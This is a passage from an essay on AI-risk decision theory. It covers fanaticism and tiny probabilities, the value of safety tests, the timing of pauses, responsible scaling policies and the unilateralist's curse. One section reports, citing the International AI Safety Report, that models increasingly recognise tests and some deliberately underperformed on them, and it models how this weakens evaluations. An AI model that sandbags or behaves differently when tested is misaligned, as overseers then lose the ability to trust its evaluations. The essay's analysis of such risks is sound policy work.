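The best-known illustration is *Pascal's mugging*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named and the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold with Blaise Pascal as the victim. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him many times over tomorrow. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying, but whatever small probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make paying worthwhile. The mugger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

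One reply is that a promise becomes less believable as the promised reward grows. If Pascal's credence falls faster than the reward rises, no promise is large enough to persuade him. This reply works fairly well against muggers but helps less with human extinction, because the case for a vast future population doesn't rest on a stranger's word.

Moral uncertainty can also lead to fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suppose that you and every theory you take seriously rank simple gambles by expected utility. They also suppose that you prefer one option to another whenever some theory does and none prefers the other. By Harsanyi's theorem, your utilities must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with a positive weight for each. If one theory puts no upper limit on value, the sum has no upper limit either, so you must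 be a fanatic however little credence you give that theory. My Favourite Theory and normative externalism avoid this result, but they have the problems described earlier.

### A government and a donor

A government does not need to accept any of this to act on AI risk. Median expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are several per cent, which is not tiny. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% and a government can reduce it to 4.9%. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that reduction saves 8 million lives in expectation.

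One person's effect may be far smaller. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000, which would certainly prevent one death if it went to a malaria charity. Suppose the donor could instead fund work on AI safety that cuts the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. The figure is invented, as is the number of future lives in the table:

| Lives that count | Expected lives saved by one donor | Expected lives saved by a million donors |
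|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people now alive | 0.8 | 800,000 |
| 10^16 future people | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Malaria nets are slightly better if only living people count, but the safety work is about a million times better if future people count too. The figure of 10^16 is not extreme in this debate, since *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) cites Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster of galaxies could contain 10^23 people.

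Moral doubt makes little difference to the donor's calculation. Suppose she is 99.9% sure that only living people count. Suppose also that a life has the same value on both theories. The safety work still saves 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 lives in expectation, or about 1,001, almost all of which come from the theory she thinks is false.

But the donor isn't quite in Pascal's position. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that people who work against extinction slightly change a probability that is already substantial, as a voter does in an election. If the risk is 5%, the donor lowers it to 4.99999999%. Both extinction and survival remain real possibilities whatever she does, and only the difference she makes is tiny. Tarsney thinks she should care about how things turn out rather than about the difference she personally makes.

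### Ignoring tiny chances

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Suppose the donor ignores chances below one in a billion. Her gift would change the risk of extinction by only one in ten billion, so she does nothing about it. A million donors following the same rule would also do nothing, although together they could have cut the risk by one in ten thousand. A foundation with their combined $2 billion would have counted the whole effect. It is hard to see why the value of the work should depend on how many people fund it.

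The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring tiny probabilities on the ground that we live only once, so someone who keeps taking long shots will probably die before any of them succeeds. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in morality, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, and some of their long shots will succeed. That is right if the gambles are independent, but not if they all depend on the same unknown fact. A million people who pay the mugger are no more likely than one to find that he has magic powers.

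Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is spread over more than two billion seconds, so the chance that it begins in any particular second averages about one in fifty billion. Someone who applied the threshold to each second would ignore the catastrophe completely.

*Tail discounting* avoids this problem. You put the possible outcomes in order from worst to best, then ignore the extremes at each end up to a fixed total probability. The mugger's reward is far enough out in the tail to be ignored, but the 5% chance of extinction in the donor's case is much too large to be. Tarsney notes that for a small change in a middling risk, tail discounting gives just as much weight to the stakes as ordinary expected value does. Petra Kosonen similarly argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who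 ignore tiny probabilities can still give priority to the far future.

A stricter rule would always favour a sure benefit over a small enough change in probability, whatever was at stake. Tarsney proves that such a rule leads to circular preferences. Suppose a machine will release one of a thousand numbered balls, and there is one policy for each ball. Each policy brings one benefit whatever happens, but destroys 1,001 such benefits if its ball comes out. Someone who won't give up a sure benefit to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of loss accepts every policy. They gain 1,000 benefits but lose 1,001, whichever ball comes out. With a threshold of one in a billion, the same result takes a billion policies. Tarsney accepts that such a long circle is less worrying in practice, but still considers it a serious drawback.

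### Putting a ceiling on value

The other standard response is *bounded value*, the view that the value of outcomes approaches a limit that no outcome can exceed. Suppose the first life saved is worth about one unit, and saving lives can never be worth more than 10 billion units in total. The donor's gift is then worth less than one unit, however many people the future holds, and the malaria nets are the better choice. If the ceiling is a trillion units, the gift is worth about 100 and the safety work is the better choice. Someone has to choose the ceiling, as with a cap on benefits under an absolute prohibition.

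Any ceiling on value means that saving further lives eventually counts for almost nothing. A second million pounds does less for a person than the first, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why saving one person should matter less because you have already saved two others. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. One brings 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other brings 10^80 happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

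The value of an act would also depend on people it cannot affect. If the ceiling applies to the world's whole history, how much good the donor does depends partly on how well life went in ancient Egypt or in distant galaxies.

Such a ceiling may not even favour the malaria nets. Tarsney considers someone who thinks that humanity will probably survive and have a very good future. In that case, the world will probably end near the ceiling, where saving one more life adds almost nothing, whereas extinction would leave it far below. Even a minute cut in the risk of extinction can then be worth more than the life, so a donor who adopted bounded value to avoid fanaticism could still give to the same cause as the fanatic.

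### Why the dispute is hard to settle

The trouble with both escapes is part of a more general problem. In Beckstead and Thomas's story, you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for about a 99.8% chance of a hundred, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades you have less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any more years, and you die that night. To avoid this, you must either refuse one of the trades, however many years the devil adds, or deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off.

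The main positive argument for fanaticism is that benefits to separate people should not depend on one another. Suppose you can help a billion strangers in one of two ways. The first gives one of them, chosen at random, an extra year of life. The second has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving all of them an extra year and a day, and otherwise does nothing. Each person has the same chance of benefiting under both plans, but the benefit is larger under the second. It seems you should choose the second for everyone's sake, although it will almost certainly help nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that full fanaticism needs further premises, because a view based on average welfare could allow this choice and still limit how valuable an outcome can be.

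A broader principle, *separability*, says that a comparison between two options should not depend on lives that neither affects. It supports fanaticism in many cases, but Russell shows that it cannot hold without restriction if only the number of happy lives matters. In Russell's example, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. Gamble W creates 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Gambles X and Y each have the same probabilities as W, but every possible result is one life smaller, so W is better than either. By separability, W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than X here and Y there. Russell then uses a second coin to link the gambles. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice W's result. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y together therefore always create the same number of lives as W in both places,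 so neither pair can be better if only the number of lives matters.

The main argument against fanaticism also uses W. Each possible result adds one life to W's expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total has no limit, but every actual result is finite. A fanatic therefore prefers W to each of its possible results. If she plays and creates 1,024 lives, she will want to exchange them for another play, even though the second play is no better than the first. She knows before she plays that she will want this whatever the result. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism leads to gambles like this even without expected value theory, assuming only that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

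The objection is strong against fanaticism as a principle for all possible choices, but weaker against giving weight to a one-in-ten-billion cut in a 5% risk, because no donor will ever be offered a gamble with infinitely many prizes. Russell finds that restricted versions of separability still support fanaticism if combined with stronger assumptions, and leaves the question open.

### Acting before anyone settles it

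A decision-maker should first check whether the choice depends on the dispute. For a government, it often won't. If a safety programme is worth its cost for people now alive, at probabilities the government can defend, officials can leave the far future out of the calculation. If it is worth its cost only when they add 10^16 future lives, or a theory to which they give 0.1% credence, they should say so and show the result without that addition. They shouldn't delete every theory with less than 1% credence, because the result would then depend on how they count theories, as it does with My Favourite Theory.

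It helps an individual to ask what would happen if many people did the same. If their efforts add up to a substantial change in the risk, as the million donors' gifts do, the small size of one share is a poor reason to ignore it. If all the efforts would fail together, as with the mugger, having more people try doesn't help. Wilkinson's example of a long shot is research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day sustain infinitely many happy lives if the universe has the right structure. If it has the wrong structure, the research can't achieve this however many people fund it.

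The donor also needs some reason to think that her gift lowers the risk. Suppose she is 60% confident that it cuts the risk by one in ten billion and 40% confident that it raises the risk by the same amount. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the expected gain is still 200,000 lives. If her confidence that the gift cuts the risk drops to 50%, the expected gain is zero, and at 40% she should expect a loss of 200,000 lives. With stakes this large, a slight change of opinion about the direction of the effect matters more than anything she knows about malaria, so she should check the direction before she relies on the size of the stakes.

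In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can sometimes reasonably do without it. On his view, she could set the calculation aside. This is a fair response to the mugger, but she still wouldn't know where decision theory starts to break down, and a one-in-ten-billion change in a real risk may or may not be past that point.

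Tarsney suggests that rationality may require neither fanaticism nor its opposite, so a person can have no settled preference between a certain benefit and a tiny change in the risk of an enormous loss. The donor may then choose either charity, as long as she treats each choice as a commitment that limits later ones. She could buy malaria nets this year and again next year. But she would have to stop if she saw that one more such choice would make it certain that she had done less good than if she had never started.

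## When to wait, and what waiting costs

The regulator could also put off part of the decision and try to learn more first. *Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more, and it matters most when one of the options is irreversible. For example, a company that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them next year. Once it has published them, nobody can recall them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

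Option value does not always favour caution, because delay can also do irreversible harm. For example, patients could die whom AI-designed drugs would have saved. The regulator therefore has to compare what it could learn by waiting with what would be lost.

### What a test is worth

At *p* = 10%, Staged is the best policy, with an expected value of 47. If the regulator could learn for certain whether AI is controllable before choosing a policy, it would choose Proceed if AI is controllable (a 90% chance) and Pause if not. The expected value would then be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Perfect knowledge would be worth 90 - 47 = 43 points, and no evidence about *p* can be worth more than that.

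Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one catches 70% of hard-to-control systems and raises a false alarm for 10% of controllable ones. (The payoffs for Staged already allow for tests during development. This is an extra test, and its result arrives before the regulator chooses.) The four possible results have these probabilities:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 7% | 3% |
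| AI is controllable | 9% | 81% |

The alarm sounds 16% of the time. When it does, the chance that AI is hard to control is 7 in 16, or about 44%, and Pause is best, with an expected value of 16.9. When it doesn't, the chance is 3 in 84, or 3.6%, and Staged is best, at 68.2. Before the test, the regulator's expected value is therefore 0.16 × 16.9 + 0.84 × 68.2 = 60, which is 13 points higher than it would be without the test. More than half of the alarms are false, but switching from Staged to Pause loses only 50 points if the alarm is false and saves 250 if it is correct.

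A test has value only if its result could change the choice. If it caught only 40% of hard-to-control systems and raised false alarms for 30% of the others, an alarm would raise *p* to 13% and a pass would lower it to 9%. The staged option is best at both figures, so the regulator would make the same choice either way.

The test result also has to come before the irreversible step. Suppose the regulator starts with Staged while the test runs, and in half of the hard-to-control cases the damage is already irreversible when the alarm sounds. The test is then worth about 4 points instead of 13. If the alarm comes too late in three-quarters of those cases, the regulator would do better to ignore it.

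Holding everything back until the result arrives avoids this problem, but the regulator loses points by waiting, and only what it learns in the meantime can make up for them. If the delay loses it 5 points, it still gains 8 overall. If the delay would lose it more than 13, it should begin Staged without the test.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues, who wrote their report with guidance from more than 100 experts, describe an *evidence dilemma* in AI policy. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks.

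Rules based on training compute illustrate the first danger. Some governments set a threshold for the amount of calculation used to train a model, and use it to decide which models need extra precautions. But developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, so a model can stay below the threshold and still become more dangerous. Waiting is also risky, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

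Waiting helps only if the evidence improves, and in one respect it has been getting worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that some have deliberately underperformed on tests in experiments. In the running example, if such behaviour cut the share of hard-to-control systems that the test catches from 70% to 30%, the test's value would fall from 13 points to 3, and if the share fell below 18%, the test would be worth nothing.

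Trusting a poor test is much worse than having none. If officials believe the test catches 90% of hard-to-control systems, a pass would lower their estimate of *p* to about 1.2%, and they would choose Proceed. But if the test catches only 30%, following it has an expected value of 13.7, 33 points lower than choosing Staged without a test.

The dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce some, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures cost little compared with a halt, governments can reverse them, and they make later tests more informative. They are a sensible first step for a regulator that does not yet know whether a halt will be necessary.

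### The price of a delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed recent argument against long delays in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, much as the present-people theory does, and leaves future generations for another paper. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you, rather than to playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

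The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *d* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 - *d*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *d* is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, *d* would have to be below 33%.

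These figures are average life expectancies, so they don't show how the years are distributed among people. Bostrom notes that *d* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill nine people in ten would pass the test, because the survivors' 1,400 years average out at 140 years per person. Few people would find such a launch acceptable. His later models account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives and give extra weight to the worst off, and he says that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

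The timing models are more useful, because they allow safety research to lower the risk during a delay. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which research reduces *d*. The best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*d*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ - *m*₁)]

If waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevents, the best delay is zero. Suppose research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. At an initial risk of 5%, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime, so it is better to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months at an initial risk of 20% and 9.4 years at 50%. Faster research shortens the longest delays because the work is finished sooner. If research makes no progress, waiting is pointless unless the risk is so high that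 nobody should ever launch.

Bostrom gets the 2.5% by dividing 1 by the 40 years that people have left, which would be right if people died at the same rate at every age. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people now alive are fairly young and will not die for decades, so the model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. The next table applies the same formula with other rates. The last row counts only humanity's survival, not individual deaths, and uses an invented 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI.

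| What is lost each year while waiting | Best delay if *d* = 10% | Best delay if *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die (Bostrom's assumption) | None | 8 months |
| 0.8% of people die (today's rate) | 4 years | 11 years |
| 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 22 years | 29 years |

The delay in the middle row is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, correcting one assumption turns a delay of months into one of years, and changing the moral view adds nearly two more decades. Other assumptions shorten the delay. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, and each future year counts 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's eight-month delay falls to zero.

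Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival would not wait for perfect safety. In the bottom row, the risk remaining at launch is about 0.9%, because by then further research reduces it no faster than other dangers accumulate. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier timing model, also found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. It added that selfish actors should be willing to take larger risks.

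Bostrom also drops the assumption that research progresses at a constant rate. Once a superintelligence is ready to launch, researchers can study the actual system, so he supposes that they reduce the risk very quickly for about four months and fairly quickly for another year. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach that point fast and pause there, usually for months or a few years. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. But one can accept the argument for the late pause without accepting the argument for rushing to reach it, which depends heavily on the high death rate and on leaving out future generations.

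Safety tests improve the outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, although by less than 4%. They lengthen the average delay in four scenarios and shorten it in the other four. A regulator with good tests would therefore do better to plan its response to each result than to fix a launch date.

A real pause could also go wrong in ways the formula leaves out. Less careful developers might catch up, or work might move into secret military programmes. Chips and training methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. If governments pause too early and nothing seems to happen, they may refuse to pause again when it would do more good.

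A pause may also be hard to end, even if nobody wants a permanent ban. In Bostrom's example, the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, and each would prefer to wait another 20 years. When those 20 years are over, their successors have the same reason to wait.

### Stopping before anyone knows the danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team defends a much longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Developers used more than 10^24 calculations to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, but people could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful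 than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such research cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10^24 calculations today would, in a little over four years, need fewer than 10^22 and escape monitoring altogether. They dislike restricting research but think a halt could not last without it.

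They admit other drawbacks. People would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse their new powers of surveillance. If the United States halted alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both halted but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues are deeply pessimistic about whether researchers can make superintelligence safe in time, but they argue that even a 10% risk of extinction would justify a halt. The table above suggests that this depends on what people value. With a 10% risk and steady research, a delay of decades is best in the bottom row but not in the other two. People who care only about those now alive can still favor a delay of decades if they are pessimistic enough. In Bostrom's own model, the best delay is 35.5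 years if the initial risk is 99% and research lowers it by 1% a year.

The two proposals also differ on when to stop. Bostrom wants to pause late, when there is a finished system to study. Scher and colleagues want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, and by then there would be more chips in more places. In the running example, a late test is more accurate, but its result may come after the irreversible step.

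Testers already struggle with models that recognise tests, which is a reason not to rely entirely on a late pause. But this does not by itself justify starting a decades-long halt now. Governments could first find out where the chips are and agree on inspections, so that they could stop later if necessary. The draft treaty's staged version similarly begins with measures to build trust and share information. This would preserve the option of a halt with only a small part of its downsides, although the option would lose value if secret facilities spread in the meantime.

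A halt also needs a rule for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that include several years of success in solving the problems of misaligned AI and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. The second condition could be almost impossible to meet, since eight weeks of argument in the 2023 adversarial collaboration changed the two camps' views very little. With a fixed end date, however, the halt would end even if research had failed. A better rule might end the halt on a set date unless governments publish the evidence for renewing it.

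### Waiting for better moral answers

A decision-maker could also wait for moral knowledge. In the earlier example with three moral theories, Staged had the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 63. If the regulator could learn which theory was true, it could always choose that theory's best policy and score 100, so this knowledge would be worth 37 points.

Nobody can run a test for moral truth, and ordinary study would help far less than such a test. Suppose a year of reading and debate were equally likely to raise or lower the regulator's credence in the long-run theory by ten percentage points, with the other two theories sharing the rest in the same ratio as before. The regulator would choose Pause if its credence rose and Staged if it fell, and its expected score would rise by less than 2 points. The delay would be justified only if it lowered the expected score by less than that gain.

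Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, have proposed waiting on a far larger scale. In a *long reflection*, humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level, then work out what is of value before doing anything vast and irreversible, such as settling other star systems. According to *Long reflection* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum entry, Ord has suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill perhaps a million years.

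Waiting is attractive because it could prevent a permanent moral mistake. People in the past were confident about moral views that now seem terrible, and people today may be making similar mistakes. If humanity's future could last for billions of years, even a million-year delay would take up only a small part of it.

One objection is that humanity could not reach the starting point for the reflection without making the choices it wants to postpone. To remove nearly all risk of extinction, it might have to set up a world government, alter human abilities or decide who may settle in space. Each of these could be irreversible, and humanity was supposed to reflect on them first.

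The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the pause would be stable. Small, ordinary choices about technology, work and family add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) argues that preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and a government with that much power might never give it up.

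The reflection might also produce poor philosophy, which would defeat the purpose of the delay. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people can do moral philosophy well when cut off from the practical choices it concerns. Larks (2022), in *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, adds that limits on material progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

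Waiting also favors some moral views over others. On the present-people theory, centuries of reflection would be a disaster if they held back medicine, because everyone now alive would die before the reflection ended. The proposal therefore has the same weakness as the principle of moral caution, which works only when refraining is clearly innocent. A defender can reply that rushing ahead imposes a view too, and that a dull or overcontrolled world may be better than extinction. That reply is a good reason to avoid irreversible choices when little is lost by doing so, such as permanent claims to resources in space that nobody can use yet, but a much weaker reason to hold back medicines that people need now.

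### Limits that depend on test results

Following Staged unless the alarm sounds is a simple *if-then commitment*, a promise the decision-maker makes in advance to take a certain step if a test shows a certain danger. Such a promise can ease the evidence dilemma, because people who disagree about whether the danger will arise may still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic, who thinks the alarm will probably never sound, should expect to lose little by accepting the limit.

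For this to work, the decision-maker needs a threshold that a test can detect and must test often enough to catch a system before it passes that threshold. The safeguards must also be ready in time, and someone has to make sure that the promised step follows. Bostrom similarly says that safety tests have value only if decision-makers are willing and able to respond to them. In the running example, if the regulator has only a 50% chance of pausing after an alarm, the test is worth 6.5 points instead of 13.

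Many AI developers have published commitments of this kind. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to write safety frameworks for their most capable models, and 12 published or updated one in 2025. In the versions Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI commits to halting development of a model that could create unprecedented new routes to severe harm until its safeguards meet a set standard. Meta commits to not releasing a model it rates high risk and to stopping development of one it rates critical.

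Some developers have acted on these promises. In 2025 several could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold, and they added stronger safeguards without waiting for proof. That is the right response when a missed danger would do more harm than a false alarm. But the safeguards still let the companies release their models, so the episode does not show that they would accept a long halt. There are no standard outside audits, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly.

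Anthropic's commitment has the best-documented history. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections that each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions:

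| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extends the time between evaluations from three months to six |
| May 2025 | Stops requiring its stricter security standard to cover sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Replaces the policy with a new version that adds safety roadmaps and regular risk reports |
| April 2026 | States that the company remains free to pause, and lets its oversight trust request outside reviews of risk reports |
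| May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

In its first-year review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Revising a rule after learning that part of it does not work is reasonable, and publishing the lapses helped outsiders judge the changes.

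The February 2026 revision, by contrast, removed the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also blamed the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. The company added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

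A pause by one company may gain little time if its rivals carry on. But the company already knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and a commitment to pause is useful mainly because it still applies when pausing would set the company back. Being free to pause is much weaker than being committed to it, because any company without such a policy is also free to pause. If outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a developer will stop after an alarm, the test in the running example is worth less than 3 points to them.

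## What one person or company should do when others judge differently

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals would have kept going. In this and many other decisions about AI, several companies, governments or employees face the same choice, judge it differently, and can each act without the others' consent. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, they can make a predictable mistake as a group.

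### When the most optimistic judge decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When any one member can act alone, a group tends to take harmful steps too often, because the member with the highest opinion of a step decides for everyone. This tendency is called the *unilateralist's curse*.

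Suppose a step has a true value of -1, so nobody should take it. Each actor estimates its value with a normally distributed random error (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. A single actor goes ahead only if the error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If five actors judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841^5, or 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With twenty actors, at least one goes ahead 97% of the time.

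Only the highest of these actors' estimates counts, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high, even when none of the actors is selfish or biased. The winner of an auction often pays too much for the same reason.

The mirror case arises when a good step needs everyone's agreement, as with a treaty that all signatories must ratify. If the step is worth +1 and any one of five actors can block it, someone does so 58% of the time. The same five AI companies could therefore be too quick to release a dangerous model and too slow to agree on a useful pause. The next table compares ways for five actors to decide:

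| How the five decide | Step worth -1 goes ahead | Step worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act alone | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Any one can block | Almost 0% | 42% |
| One chosen actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* notes that the result depends on actors not correcting for their situation, and many people don't. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. People often acted when the step looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome sometimes held them back, but the tendency to act was usually stronger. Reluctance had more effect when only a few people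 could act and they knew the stakes were high, which is roughly the position of the leading AI companies.

### Deliberate, defer or hold back

The obvious remedy is for the actors to share evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This fails if they do not know who the others are, or if the information is dangerous to share. They may also disagree even after full discussion, as the two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did.

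They could then hold a vote. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this kind of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought", since outvoted members can still believe they were right. But the 3% in the table holds only if the actors' errors are independent. If a shared bias makes all five overestimate the step's value by a further 1 point, a majority approves the harmful step half the time.

A vote can also leave out people who should have a say. Suppose ten companies consider building a dangerous system and six decide against it. If only companies able to release the system can vote, the four that built it will decide without the six most cautious companies. Including everyone affected would be fairer but harder to organise.

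Another remedy is to defer to an authority. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until a conference the following February agreed on safety guidelines. This fails when authorities compete, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. It also fails if the authority is captured, meaning it serves those it is supposed to control. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), experts said the two companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. If they succeeded, official approval of a model would be much weaker evidence that it was safe.

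An actor who can't consult anyone can still require more evidence before taking a step. It should ask what the step is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. Suppose such steps are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and each actor's estimate has an independent error with the same standard deviation. An actor whose estimate is +1 should expect a value of about +0.5, because part of a high estimate is usually error. If four others each estimated a value below zero, the expected value falls to about -0.5.

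With four actors in this position, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each should act only if it estimates the step's value at above 1. The chance that someone takes a step worth -1 then falls from 50% to 9%, while a step worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But if one of the four ignores the rule, the chance of the harmful step rises to 21%. An actor who wrongly believes that others could act will also be too cautious, taking a step worth +1 only 50% of the time instead of 84%.

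*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, historically, acting alone has mostly turned out well. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed that the US military position in Vietnam was hopeless, although most of his colleagues with access would probably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that outsiders might have voted for the leak. They also accept that defiance can help in a society that is too deferential. The curse is therefore a reason to be more cautious about acting alone, but a weaker one where institutions already suppress dissent.

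### Releasing a powerful model

Publishing a model's weights fits the theory closely. One developer can do it, the effects reach everyone, and nobody can reverse it. A developer considering publication should therefore ask why others with similar models have held back. Their holding back is evidence against publishing if their tests worried them, but not if they only wanted to protect their profits.

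Whether to release a model also depends on what is already public. Once a rival has published an equally capable model, a second release adds much less danger. Before that, the developer can let outside testers use the model on its own servers, so it can still withdraw access.

The optimists in a company need not make the final decision. A company that also listens to its doubters uses more than its most optimistic estimate. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt does not show that the model was too dangerous to release.

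### Joining, leaving or staying

A researcher who takes a job at an AI company rarely decides anything alone. The effect of taking the job depends on how the researcher differs from whoever would otherwise have it, and on how much the work contributes to the AI race. An unusually good safety researcher may do a lot of good by joining. Someone who would speed up training about as much as the next applicant changes little by joining or refusing. As with the donor, a small effect still counts if it is part of a large one.

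When worried employees resign, they change the balance of opinion among those who remain. Suppose ten researchers advise on releases and five are worried. If three of the worried ones resign, an even split becomes a majority of five to two in favour of release. But people who stay may come to see the risks differently because their friends, status and wealth depend on the company. A worried employee could write down in advance what would make them leave, such as a release over the safety team's objections, and show it to someone outside the company.

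An employee who disagrees with their company has options other than silence and resignation, such as signing a joint statement. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if this ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A joint statement protects its signatories better than a lone protest. It also gives outsiders better evidence, though the signatories' opinions are not all independent.

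### Warning the public

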